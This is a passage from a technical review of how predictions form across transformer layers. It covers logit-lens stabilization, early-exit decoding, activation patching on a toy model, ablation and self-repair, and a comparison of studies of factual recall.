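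The location is fairly consistent across datasets. In Llama, it was layer 18 on three datasets and layer 23 on the graduate-level questions of SuperGPQA, where accuracy then fell from 41% to 32%. After fine-tuning on SuperGPQA, it was layer 18 on that dataset too.

The format of the labels also affects how much accuracy improves in the later layers. On the science questions of QASC, Qwen's steepest improvement came at layer 25 whether the options had letters, ordinary numerals or roman numerals. Accuracy then rose from 73% at that layer to 75% at the output with ordinary numerals, but from 57% to 77% with roman numerals.

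The jump may partly reflect when the option's letter reaches the last position. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, the winning option's letter became decodable later than the option itself, so a lens that ranks letters could show a sudden jump even if the model had selected the option earlier.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that one could remove the layers after the Hard Decision Layer, up to 44% of Llama's layers, and keep competitive accuracy. But according to their own lens readings, stopping at layer 18 would lower Llama's accuracy by 14 to 17 percentage points on three of the four datasets.

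### Lower places tend to settle later

Sampling from the output probabilities also depends on the tokens ranked below the top one. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) extends the definition of stabilization to these tokens. The $k$-th place in the ranking settles at the earliest layer from which the token holding it no longer changes.

A logit lens applied to GPT2-XL on 60,000 tokens of news text showed that the top five places in the ranking of predicted tokens tend to settle in order, starting with the first. An image classifier showed the same pattern, and so did the first three places in a speech recognizer. The analysis included only cases where the top place had settled by 85% of the depth. This selection makes the top place more likely to appear to settle first, but it doesn't explain the order among the others.

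Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model works on one place in its ranking of candidate tokens at a time, then moves to the next. They support this with a linear classifier that predicted from GPT2-XL's hidden state which place would settle next, with 91% accuracy compared with 20% for chance.

But the first four places also tended to settle in order in an untrained GPT2-XL with random weights, which suggests a simpler explanation. In a large set of scores, the highest few are usually the furthest apart, so an addition of a given size is less likely to change the top place than the fourth. The top place also has a neighbor on only one side, so there are fewer ways for it to change.

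An intervention by Lioubashevski and colleagues doesn't rule this out. They chose two positions in the same text where GPT2-XL made the same prediction but with different stabilization depths. When they copied the state from the earlier-settling position into the later-settling one, the leader often stopped changing at the layer where they inserted it. Either a switch inside the copied state or a large lead could cause this.

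Whatever the cause, if a token settles into its rank early, that is some evidence that it is a good candidate. When GPT2-XL's top-ranked token was wrong, the second-ranked token was right 32% of the time if it had settled into second place at least seven layers before the output, and 17% of the time if it got there only at the last layer.

### When later layers overturn a correct answer

Later layers can also make an answer worse. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 examples of a classification task, such as identifying a text's sentiment or topic, followed by a new case. The examples were all labeled correctly in some prompts and all labeled incorrectly in others, with every member of one class given the label of another.

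Accuracy measured with a logit lens was similar in the early layers whether the prompt contained correct or wrong examples. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the two accuracy curves separated between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. Accuracy then kept rising with correct examples and fell with wrong ones.

Halawi and colleagues then removed the layers after layer 16 from GPT-J. Over 14 datasets, average accuracy with wrong examples rose from 37.4% to 47.7%, while accuracy with correct examples fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Removing just the attention heads in those layers raised accuracy with wrong examples almost as much, to 47.6%, but removing just the MLP blocks raised it only to 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues found that some of the late heads attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. Removing late layers helped much less in GPT-NeoX, where accuracy with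 wrong examples rose from 45.2% to 46.1%.

Like layer 4 of the toy model, these heads bring information from earlier tokens to the last position late in the network. Whether this changes the leading candidate depends on what the earlier tokens contain, so the same late layers can preserve a correct answer in one prompt and overturn it in another.

Later layers also matter more for some inputs than for others within the same task. Gong and colleagues studied TabPFN-3, a transformer that classifies rows of a table by comparing them with labelled rows. They followed its predictions through 24 layers on 272 datasets. For 72.2% of the rows, the predicted class settled early and didn't change again. For another 15.8%, the prediction left its final class and then returned to it. For the rest, it reached the final class later or switched repeatedly.

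Rows that were hard to distinguish from rows of other classes tended to switch more, and their accuracy improved more between the early and late layers. Poor decoding of the early layers doesn't fully explain why depth helps. When Gong and colleagues trained a separate readout for each layer, average accuracy on 72 of the datasets still rose from 82.2% at the third layer to 85.6% at the last. The internal states kept changing substantially, especially near the output, even for rows whose predicted class had settled early. These proportions may not apply to language models, which choose among many thousands of tokens.

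### Early exit as a test

Early exit is a practical test of whether the later layers matter. A program stops the computation at an intermediate layer, picks the next token from the state there and continues the text. Researchers then count how often the output differs from the full model's.

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential early-exit method called CALM. It used a T5 model with eight decoder layers, which generate the output text. In the best-performing version, the model exits when the gap between the two highest probabilities exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold on sample prompts so that the finished text would, with high probability, stay within a chosen distance of the full model's.

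They also tested an ideal rule that is given the final prediction and exits at the first layer that agrees with it. It used 1.2 to 1.5 layers per token, depending on the task, with no loss of quality. This figure can be lower than the average stabilization depth because it counts layers only up to the first match, even if the leading candidate changes again later. A rule based on confidence, which had to keep the text close to the full model's, used 5.7 layers per token for news summaries, 3.4 for translation and 1.7 for answering questions. At best, generation was about three times as fast.

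CALM's results don't carry over directly to ordinary language models, because Schuster and colleagues trained T5 to make predictions from every layer. Exiting early also leaves gaps for later tokens, which attend to earlier tokens at every layer. A token that exits at layer 3 has no states above that layer, so CALM copies its last state into the layers above. A changed output can therefore come from these copied states as well as from skipping layers that would have changed the leading candidate.

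Shen and Zou (2026) report in *River-LLM* that more than half of all tokens could in theory exit early without changing the output, but that dealing with the missing states uses up most of the time saved. Some systems from 2024 and 2025 instead use early exit only to draft tokens, which the full model then checks. Shen and Zou's own method sends each exiting token through copies of the remaining layers, with weights rounded to 4 bits, and made generation 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast.

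On grade-school math problems, Llama 3.2 1B ran an average of 3.8 of its 16 layers at full precision, and its next token matched the full model's 98% of the time. Every later layer still ran in a less precise form, so this doesn't show that the prediction had settled by layer 4. A 2% mismatch can also matter, since it amounts to about two tokens in a 100-token solution. Accuracy on these problems fell from 33.5% to 29.3%.

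Newer models may offer less room for skipping layers. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested a rule that uses advance knowledge of how similar each layer's logits are to the final ones. They set the required similarity so that accuracy on MMLU fell by no more than about five points. Llama2-7B, from 2023, could then skip 4.7% of its layers, compared with 0.2% for Llama3-8B and 0.1% for Qwen3-8B. But OpenAI's OSS-20B, from 2025, could skip 7.3%. Wei and colleagues also found that larger models generally offer more room for early exit.

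These numbers are small partly because Wei and colleagues applied the final unembedding to intermediate states without a trained translation. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) compared results with and without a trained translation matrix halfway through Qwen2.5-0.5B. It counted an early token as acceptable if it was among the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the full model's probability. At most 1.4% of early tokens were acceptable without a translation, compared with 61–78% with one.

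The share of tokens that can exit early also depends heavily on the type of text. Kaplan placed a trained readout at layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and set the confidence threshold separately for each type of text, so that 90% of the tokens that exited early would be acceptable. On arithmetic word problems, 96% of tokens could exit early, compared with 22% on explanations of everyday topics in English and 8% on the same topics in Chinese.

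But accuracy on individual tokens was a poor guide to whether the final answer was right. In a separate test, three models each solved all 60 arithmetic problems at full depth. With early exit at half depth and a confidence threshold of 0.7, they solved 10, 12 and 28. Only about five of the roughly 200 tokens in a response carry the answer, so errors in those tokens hardly change the average token accuracy. In one problem, a car travels 75 miles on 5 gallons and the model has to find its miles per gallon. One response included the line "Miles: 1000".

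Errors also build up, because each token becomes part of the text the model continues. When Kaplan took every token from layer 12 of a 24-layer model, the text typically stayed coherent for only about eight tokens. Predictions that are stable on text written by the full model therefore may not be stable on text that contains early-exit mistakes.

### Why a stable leader could still have changed

Stabilization depth is the depth at which the leading candidate last changes in a run. By definition, no later layer changed it, even if every later layer could have.

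In the toy model with $s = +1$, A leads by 2 after layer 3 and keeps the lead only if the veto flag is 0. If the flag is set in one in ten prompts, nine in ten runs with $s = +1$ have a stabilization depth of 3. In each of those nine, a different value at an earlier token would have reversed the answer at layer 4.

Testing more prompts of the same kind wouldn't necessarily reveal this. If the leading candidate at layer 20 stays in the lead for 99% of a large sample, stopping at that layer will rarely change the top token on similar prompts. But the sample may contain few prompts with the information that later layers respond to. Someone who tested GPT-J only on prompts with correct examples could easily conclude that its late attention heads do little, since removing them lowers accuracy on those prompts by only about one percentage point.

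The leader may also depend on later layers to stay ahead. Suppose A leads B by 1 and, in a late layer, one block subtracts 3 from that lead and another adds 3. A lens applied after each layer shows no change, but removing the block that adds 3 would put B ahead if the other block still subtracted 3. Finding out whether the leader could still change requires altering an input or an internal state and rerunning the remaining layers.

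## When interventions stop changing the output

Whether an edit made partway through a run changes the output depends on what we edit, where we edit it and what we put in its place.

### Moving a state from one run to another

The most common test is activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run, the donor, into another run, the recipient. Suppose the donor prompt is "The Louvre is in the city of" and the recipient prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of". To test layer $l$:

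1. Run the model on the donor prompt and save the residual vector at the last position after layer $l$.
2. Run the model on the recipient prompt as far as layer $l$ and replace the vector at the last position with the saved one.
3. Run the remaining layers. They now find the donor's vector at the last position and the recipient's own vectors at every earlier position.
4. Record the logits, then repeat the procedure for the other layers.

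Let $D$ be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The normalized effect of the swap is

$$e_l = \frac{D_{\text{recipient}} - D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{recipient}} - D_{\text{donor}}}$$

It is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if the recipient run ends up with the donor's logit difference.

Researchers normalize intervention effects differently, so percentages from different papers may not be comparable. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four models to judge pairs of true and false statements that differ in a single attribute. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they gave one neuron in layer 18 the value it has on the opposite statement. The total margin for the right verdicts fell from 7.78 to 3.67 logits, which they count as 53% of the effect. A swap that turned each run into its partner would have taken the margin to −7.78, so the neuron's effect is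 about 26% on the scale above. The model still favored the right verdict on average.

Several controls help rule out trivial explanations. Copying a run's own state back into it should change nothing, so any change points to a bug. Inserting a random vector of the same norm shows how much an arbitrary disturbance of that size changes the output. Copying in a state from a donor run with the same answer as the recipient shows whether mixing two runs damages the computation by itself.

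The architecture guarantees that the swap eventually works, so no control is needed to show this. After the final layer, the logits at the last position depend only on the vector there, so replacing it with the donor's gives exactly the donor's logits and an effect of 1. Before layer 1, two prompts that end in the same word at the same position have identical vectors there, so the effect is 0. The effect must therefore rise from 0 to 1 for any such pair of prompts with different outputs, in any transformer, and only where and how sharply it rises is informative.

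The rise shows when the information that distinguishes the two runs has reached the last position in a form that later layers can use. Those layers may still have to turn it into an answer.

### Swaps on the toy model

In the toy model, the recipient run has $s = +1$ and $r = 0$, and it outputs A with a final $u$ of 2. The table shows the final $u$ after we swap in the last position's state from each of three donors.

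| Donor | Donor's own $u$ | Swap at start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s=-1$, $r=0$ | −4 | 2 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| $s=+1$, $r=1$ | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| $s=-1$, $r=1$ | −8 | 2 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −8 |

The first donor differs only in the signal. Its state carries the signal in $v$ from layer 1 on, so swapping in that state flips the output to B even when the swap happens two layers before anything writes the signal into $u$.

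The second donor differs only in the veto flag, and its state flips the output only after layer 4. Until then, its last position holds exactly the same numbers as the recipient's.

With the third donor, the top token changes at layer 1, but the normalized effect stays at 0.6 until layer 4. The swap introduces the donor's signal, but layer 4 still reads the recipient's flag.

So the same run has a transition at layer 1 or layer 4, depending on the donor. An experimenter whose prompts vary only in $s$ would conclude that the model commits at layer 1.

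We can also edit only the earlier token. Changing the signal $s$ there has no effect once layer 1 has read it, but changing the flag $r$ can still flip the output until layer 4 has run. The run is therefore committed against changes to $s$ after layer 1 and to $r$ after layer 4. It is never committed against arbitrary edits at the last position, because setting $u$ to −10 after layer 4 would always produce B.

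### Sharp transitions in trained models

Gupta and colleagues used patching to test their view that a model first collects the valid options and then chooses among them. The model labelled a text as positive or negative in the donor run and answered a multiple-choice question from MMLU in the recipient run. They copied the state at the position that produces the answer from the donor run into the recipient run, one layer at a time. Pythia-6.9B still answered with one of the letters A to D when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a late one.

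The model had to switch to the donor's labels at some layer, and it did so close to the layer where a tuned lens first ranks all the valid options above every other token. The same held in GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B. This match in location suggests that the lens tracks something later layers respond to.

The swap experiment is weaker evidence for two separate phases. After an early swap, later layers can still get the set of labels from the exam prompt, whereas after a late swap the last position evidently carries the donor's set. A single gradual process could also produce this change. The experiment also measured which set of labels the answer came from, rather than the donor's particular label. Swaps between two exam questions with different answers would show when the choice of label reaches the last position.

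*Continuous Representations, Discrete Commitment*, posted in March 2026, reports a sharp transition 62–71% of the way through three small models. The transition is at about layer 8 of 12 in GPT-2 Small and somewhere between layers 16 and 20 in Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers). Swaps changed almost nothing below the transition but flipped the output above it. Swapping in random vectors of matched length, a run's own states or states from shuffled positions did not reproduce the pattern. In the two larger models, the location was stable across random seeds and patch strengths.

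The study is self-published on Zenodo, a repository that doesn't review uploads, so the percentages need replication. Its main argument is that internal states change gradually with depth while their control over the output appears suddenly. But counting how often the top token flips can make a gradual change look sudden. If the normalized effect rises by 0.1 per layer over ten layers, and the donor and recipient favor their answers equally strongly, the top token flips only when the effect passes 0.5. The study also reports a large transfer of the margin between the answers, which is better evidence of a sudden change.

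A jump of this kind would also be easy to explain without a decision. If a few attention heads in neighboring layers move the distinguishing information to the last position, swaps fail before those layers and succeed after them. With donors that differ in information that arrives there earlier or later, the transition could occur at a different depth.

### Trying to reverse a decision

Jacopin makes the stronger claim that models determine some answers early and no later layer reverses them. The experiments use a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network that approximates the outputs of the MLP blocks as sums of many features, only a few of which are active at once. A researcher can suppress a feature or add it to a run.

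Jacopin had Gemma 2 2B continue a four-line verse whose third line ended in "about", while suppressing features for words that rhyme with "about" and adding a feature for "around" at one token position at a time. The probability of "around" as the next word was about 5 in 100 million when the intervention was at any position except the last, where it reached 46%. This was one of the strongest results. Across 136 combinations of prompt and added feature, the effect peaked at the last position in 95, but the added word reached a probability of 10% in only 9.

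The peak at the last position can be explained without a plan. Jacopin chose the features by how closely their output vectors match the embeddings of particular words, and Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Adding such a vector at the last position in the final four layers therefore raises the word's logit directly. If the vector were added at an earlier position, attention would have to carry it to the last position within those four layers.

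The first version of the paper presented the result as a replication of work by Anthropic, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to choose a rhyme at the line break before the final line. A July 2026 version lists six corrections. It reports that the same edit at the line break has no effect in the open models, so the replication covers only the dependence on a single position. The claim that commitment requires more than 16 layers had rested on a comparison of two models, and the new version presents it only as a hypothesis.

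To test whether the choice of "around" could be reversed, Jacopin added a feature for "back" in the last three layers, at up to twice the strength used for "around":

| Strength of the "back" feature | Probability of "around" | Probability of "back" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.00000008% | 20.2 |
| 10 | 48.6% | 0.000012% | 15.2 |
| 20 | 50.9% | 0.0014% | 10.5 |

The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows that the contrary feature cut the lead of "around" over "back" almost in half, at a steady rate of about 2.4 logits per 5 units of strength. If this continued, the two words would tie at a strength of about 42. Jacopin concludes from the probabilities that the commitment is irrevocable, but the result shows only that it held against one feature at strengths up to 20. Another feature might have needed less strength to overturn it.

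Jacopin credits an attention head in layer 21 with sustaining the choice. In a second part of the test, the head's attention didn't respond to the contrary feature at any strength. No other result was possible, because the feature was added at layers 23 to 25, and a change there can't affect layer 21 in the same forward pass.

Another of the paper's experiments seems to contradict the claim. Gemma rhymed in 2 of 10 couplets when it ran normally and in 8 of 10 when Jacopin skipped the last two layers. Ten couplets is a very small sample, but if the difference is real, those layers often reverse the prediction by replacing a rhyme with something else. Gemma produced no rhymes when Jacopin skipped the last four layers.

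Jacopin also tested facts, using 89 pairs of prompts on Llama 3.2 1B and swapping the states at the tokens that name the subject, in blocks of four of the model's 16 layers. The swaps changed 22.5% of predictions in the first block, 17.6% in the third and none of 596 in the last. Jacopin takes this to mean that the decision is irrevocable by layer 12, counting from 0. More precisely, the output at the last position no longer depends on the states at the subject tokens by then, much as changing $s$ at the earlier token does nothing after layer 1 of the toy model. The later layers could still be turning the retrieved information into an answer, and a swap at the last position would still change the output. Causal tracing of facts relies on the same kind of edit.

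Removing an old answer is also a different test from installing a new one. When Jacopin replaced the whole state at the last position of a verse with a state from a verse with another rhyme, the original top word's logit fell by 9.7, but the intended rhyme never became the top prediction. Whether this shows commitment depends on whether any change in the output counts against it, or only a change to the intended answer.

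Jacopin acknowledges a more general explanation for this stability. Additions to the residual stream persist by default, so a strong prediction may stay in place without any mechanism that protects it. The experiments can't rule this out.

### Deleting, reordering and cutting

Deleting a layer tests whether the rest of the model can work without it. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighboring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy without retraining. Changes to the middle layers did little damage, and swapping two of them did less than deleting one. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model, leaving the output distribution nearly uninformative. Lad and colleagues regard that layer as an extension of the embedding, so deleting it leaves the rest of the network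 without usable information about the current token.

The toy model is also more robust to swapping layers than to deleting them. With $s = +1$ and $r = 0$, deleting layer 1 or layer 3 changes the output to B. But swapping any two neighboring layers leaves the final $u$ at 2, because layer 3 still runs after layer 1 and the other layers only add constants or read the earlier token. If many neighboring layers in real models can be swapped in this way, the exact layer where something happens may matter less than its rough position.

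Lad and colleagues combine these results with lens readings and counts of neuron types to propose four overlapping stages. Early layers join tokens into words and names, the next build features, later ones turn these into candidate predictions, and the last sharpen the output distribution. But robustness to deletion doesn't establish what a stage does. A middle layer may be dispensable because it does little for most tokens, because other layers do the same work, or because later layers compensate for its absence.

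Cutting attention is more selective. If we stop the last position from attending to a particular earlier token from layer $l$ onwards and the output stays the same, the prediction no longer needed direct input from that token. In the toy run with $s = +1$, cutting the link after layer 1 doesn't change the output if the flag is 0, but if the flag is 1, cutting it at layer 4 changes the output from B to A. As with swaps, the measured depth depends on what the earlier token contains.

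*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) gives a head equal attention weights over the current token and all earlier ones. This removes the head's selectivity but is milder than cutting the link, because the head still passes on an average of what those tokens contain.

### How much an ablation removes

Deleting a component's output, or replacing it with something uninformative, is called ablation. Researchers may replace the output with zeros, with its average over many prompts, or with its value on an unrelated prompt. Ahmad and colleagues show that these choices can be placed on a single scale. Let $a$ be the component's value in the run under study and $a'$ its value in a partner run with the opposite answer. Any replacement value can then be written as

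$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the component keeps its original value, and with $\lambda = -1$, it takes the partner's value, as in activation patching. With $\lambda = 0$, it favors neither answer.

In the toy model, let the component be layer 1's write to $v$, with partner runs $s = +1$ and $s = -1$. Then $v = \lambda$, and with the flag at 0 the final $u$ is $3\lambda - 1$. A leads only if $\lambda$ is above one third:

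- Replacing the write with zero gives $\lambda = 0$ and $u = -1$, so B wins.
- Suppose layer 1 normally attends only to the earlier token. Equal weights over the two positions would halve the signal, which gives $\lambda = 0.5$ and $u = 0.5$, so A still wins.
- Swapping in the partner's value gives $\lambda = -1$ and $u = -4$, so B wins by more.

The first test would suggest that the answer depends entirely on layer 1, and the second that it survives the loss of layer 1's selective reading. In trained models, Ahmad and colleagues found that zero and mean ablation correspond to different values of $\lambda$ for different prompts, so the same procedure can remove much of the signal in one case and little in another. A finding that ablation stops changing the output at some depth is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the signal the ablation removed.

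### Later layers that compensate

An ablation can remove everything a component contributes and barely change the output. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one attention block's output at the last position with its output on other prompts, then compared the change in the top token's logit with the block's direct contribution to that logit.

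For most layers and prompts, removing a block lowered the top token's logit by less than the block's direct contribution. One would expect a drop at least that large, since later layers may also depend on the block's output. Removing attention block 18 on one prompt caused attention block 20 to increase its own contribution. Late MLP blocks, which had been lowering the top token's logit, lowered it less. At middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

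An ablation can have no effect for opposite reasons, as McGrath and colleagues illustrate with a small formula. In it, a component normally writes $x = u$, where $u$ is the correct output, and later layers add $f$, so the output is $y = x + f$.

- If $f = -x$, later layers erase whatever the component writes. The output is 0 with or without it.
- If $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ when the component is missing, later layers replace the missing write. The output is $u$ with or without it.

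In the first case, the component has no lasting effect. In the second, it produces the answer in every normal run, even though deleting it does not change the output.

We can add such a backup to the toy model by inserting a layer between layers 3 and 4 that adds $3v$ to $u$ whenever the two have opposite signs. In the run with $s = +1$ and $r = 0$, $u$ is 2 and $v$ is 1 after layer 3, so the backup adds nothing. If we delete layer 3, $u$ is −1, so the backup adds 3 and the final $u$ is again 2. Deleting only layer 3 or only the backup leaves the output unchanged, so someone who tested one layer at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Deleting both changes the output to B.

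Something similar happens when GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three heads that normally copy the name into the output. The correct name's lead of 2.57 logits changed by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

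Tests on the intact model may not reveal backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that is never used. Their method therefore measures each head's effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and looks for heads whose effect grows. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, the ranking no longer identified the backups, so the response was specific to losing the main heads. To confirm that the selected heads were compensating, they froze those heads at their normal outputs and then removed the main ones, which sharply reduced the correct name's lead.

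### Where the compensation comes from

McGrath and colleagues observed self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Models don't encounter ablations in ordinary use either, so the term "self-repair" may be misleading if it is taken to mean that the model detects damage and reacts to it.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that later components can compensate when a single attention head is removed, on ordinary text and in models from several families. The paper defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The amount varied greatly from token to token. Later components restored almost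 nothing on some tokens and overcompensated on others, so that the correct token's logit was higher without the head.

Part of the effect comes from the final normalization. Removing a head usually shortens the residual vector, so the normalization scales up all the remaining contributions, even if no later layer responds to the change. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat the figure as only a rough indication. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, replacing the output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token.

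Another part comes from components that normally lower the answer's logit. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. If we remove the head, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by only 0.3. McDougall and colleagues found that two suppressing heads in GPT-2 Small accounted for 39% of the compensation for the missing name-copying heads. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in MLP blocks often accounted for a large share of the compensation, but that these neurons differed between prompts. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

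Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of it does. They varied $\lambda$ for the one or two neurons that mattered most for a true-or-false verdict and measured how much each of 81 later components supported the right verdict. Between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = -1$, a component's contribution roughly followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma$ opposes the verdict more strongly when the earlier neurons support it more strongly. When an ablation weakens those neurons, the component opposes the verdict less, which looks like a repair. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 components, and was negative for 52 of those. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at two values in between quite well.

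This account fits a component that always opposes the earlier signal better than one that switches on only when something breaks. It is also compatible with backups that appear dormant. If $c = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$, a component contributes 0 in the normal run, 1 when the earlier signal is neutral and 2 when it is reversed. The component follows the same rule in all three cases, but its contribution is zero in the normal run, where researchers usually measure it.

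The evidence comes mainly from a single task with a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose output directions correspond to words for truth or falsehood. The proportion with negative slopes may therefore differ for other tasks or components. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten later heads their intervention could reach followed the linear pattern, and all seven had negative slopes.

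Rushing and Nanda suggest another possibility for some heads: an earlier component leaves a signal that a task still needs doing, and the first head able to do the task does it and clears the signal. If that head is ablated, the signal remains and a later head does the task instead. On this view, the layer that writes the answer in a normal run is only the first of several that could have written it, so ablating the head would make the answer appear later without changing the final prediction.

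## Factual recall followed through every measurement

To complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a model has to combine a subject, "France", with a relation, "capital of". The prediction forms at the last position, on the word "is". Researchers have applied most of the methods described so far to prompts like this one, so factual recall is a good case for comparing the methods' results.

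The standard account of factual recall comes from three studies published between 2022 and 2024, on models that are old and small by current standards. Work from 2026 on newer models confirms parts of this account and complicates others.

### Damaging the subject and restoring one state

The earliest of the three is by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who introduced causal tracing. It is a form of activation patching that needs three runs:

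1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save every internal state.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model lose the answer, "Seattle".
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved state at one position and layer, and let the rest of the computation continue.

The effect of a state is the probability of the right answer in the third run minus its probability in the second.

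Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half. Restoring states at the prompt's last position also worked in the final layers, as it must in any transformer. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, they recovered up to 6.6 points. Restoring only the attention outputs there recovered 1.6.

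Meng and colleagues then restored states while holding that token's later MLP outputs at their noisy values. States from the lowest layers no longer helped, but states from higher layers still did. The MLP blocks in between therefore seem to turn an early representation of the subject into something that later layers can use. They proposed that these blocks store facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last position.

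This may not hold for every model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLP blocks are important for recall in GPT-type models, but found that recall in Qwen-based models depends more on attention.

### What is readable at the subject

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, looked at what the subject's state contains. For each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. They applied a logit lens at the subject's last token and measured the share of the top 50 tokens that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. This share rose with depth to almost 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".

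In GPT-2 XL, deleting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP blocks lowered the share by about 88%, while deleting attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. But the requested answer still ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state just before attention carried it to the last position.

A decoder built for one relation can recover the answer much earlier. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) used a single linear map per relation. For capitals, a map applied to the country's state at layer 3 gave the model's own answer 88% of the time, so "Paris" can be easy to decode at "France" in the first few layers. But for the CEOs of companies, a map applied at layer 6 gave the model's own answer only 6% of the time.

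### How the answer reaches the last position

To find out when attention carries this information to the last position, Geva and colleagues stopped that position from attending to chosen tokens over several neighboring layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J). Blocking the tokens that express the relation lowered the answer's probability by 35–45%, mostly in earlier layers. Blocking the subject's tokens lowered it by up to 60% in the middle and upper layers. Part of this second drop occurs because GPT models rely on the first token of a prompt, whatever it is. With that token left accessible, blocking the subject lowered the probability by up to 40%, still in later layers than blocking the relation did.

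Geva and colleagues also applied the unembedding to each attention block's output at the last position. In 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, the top token of at least one attention block was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention figure to 30.2%. They concluded that recall has three steps: MLP blocks add facts to the subject's state, information about the relation reaches the last position, and attention uses the relation to extract the right fact.

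Studies of the capital prompt disagree about the last step. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) used a logit lens on 225 such prompts in GPT-2 Small, whose 12 layers they number 0 to 11. At the last position, the country's name became noticeable at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. They found that two heads mainly move "France" to the last position, where a later MLP block shifts the state towards "Paris". The final layer then lowers the correct answer's score.

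In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) instead found heads in layers 14 to 21 that attend to the country and write the capital directly into the output. The two accounts partly overlap, because one of the heads in GPT-2 Small also converts some countries into their capitals. Still, models may differ in whether "Paris" first appears in the output directions during the transfer or after it.

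### Several partial pushes towards "Paris"

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, applied direct logit attribution to 106 prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. They also split each head's contribution by source token. They found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads read from the subject and raise the logits of facts about it, often including facts the prompt doesn't ask for.
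- Relation heads read from the relation and raise many possible answers. On "England has the capital city of", the strongest one favored "London", but also "Paris", "Delhi" and "Dublin".
- Mixed heads read from both.
- MLP blocks at the last position raise many answers of the requested kind, with little regard to the subject.

Leaving out components that worked against the answer, these supplied 18%, 24%, 27% and 30% of its logit, measured relative to the vocabulary's average.

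An invented example shows why such contributions can identify the answer together when none does so alone:

| Contribution | Paris | Rome | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| From the relation | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Sum | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Each contribution alone leaves "Paris" tied with another word, but their sum gives "Paris" 91% of the probability shared by the three words. The ranking in a real prompt had the same pattern. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, "France" came first, followed by "Belgium" (another country) and "Paris" (another fact about the tower).

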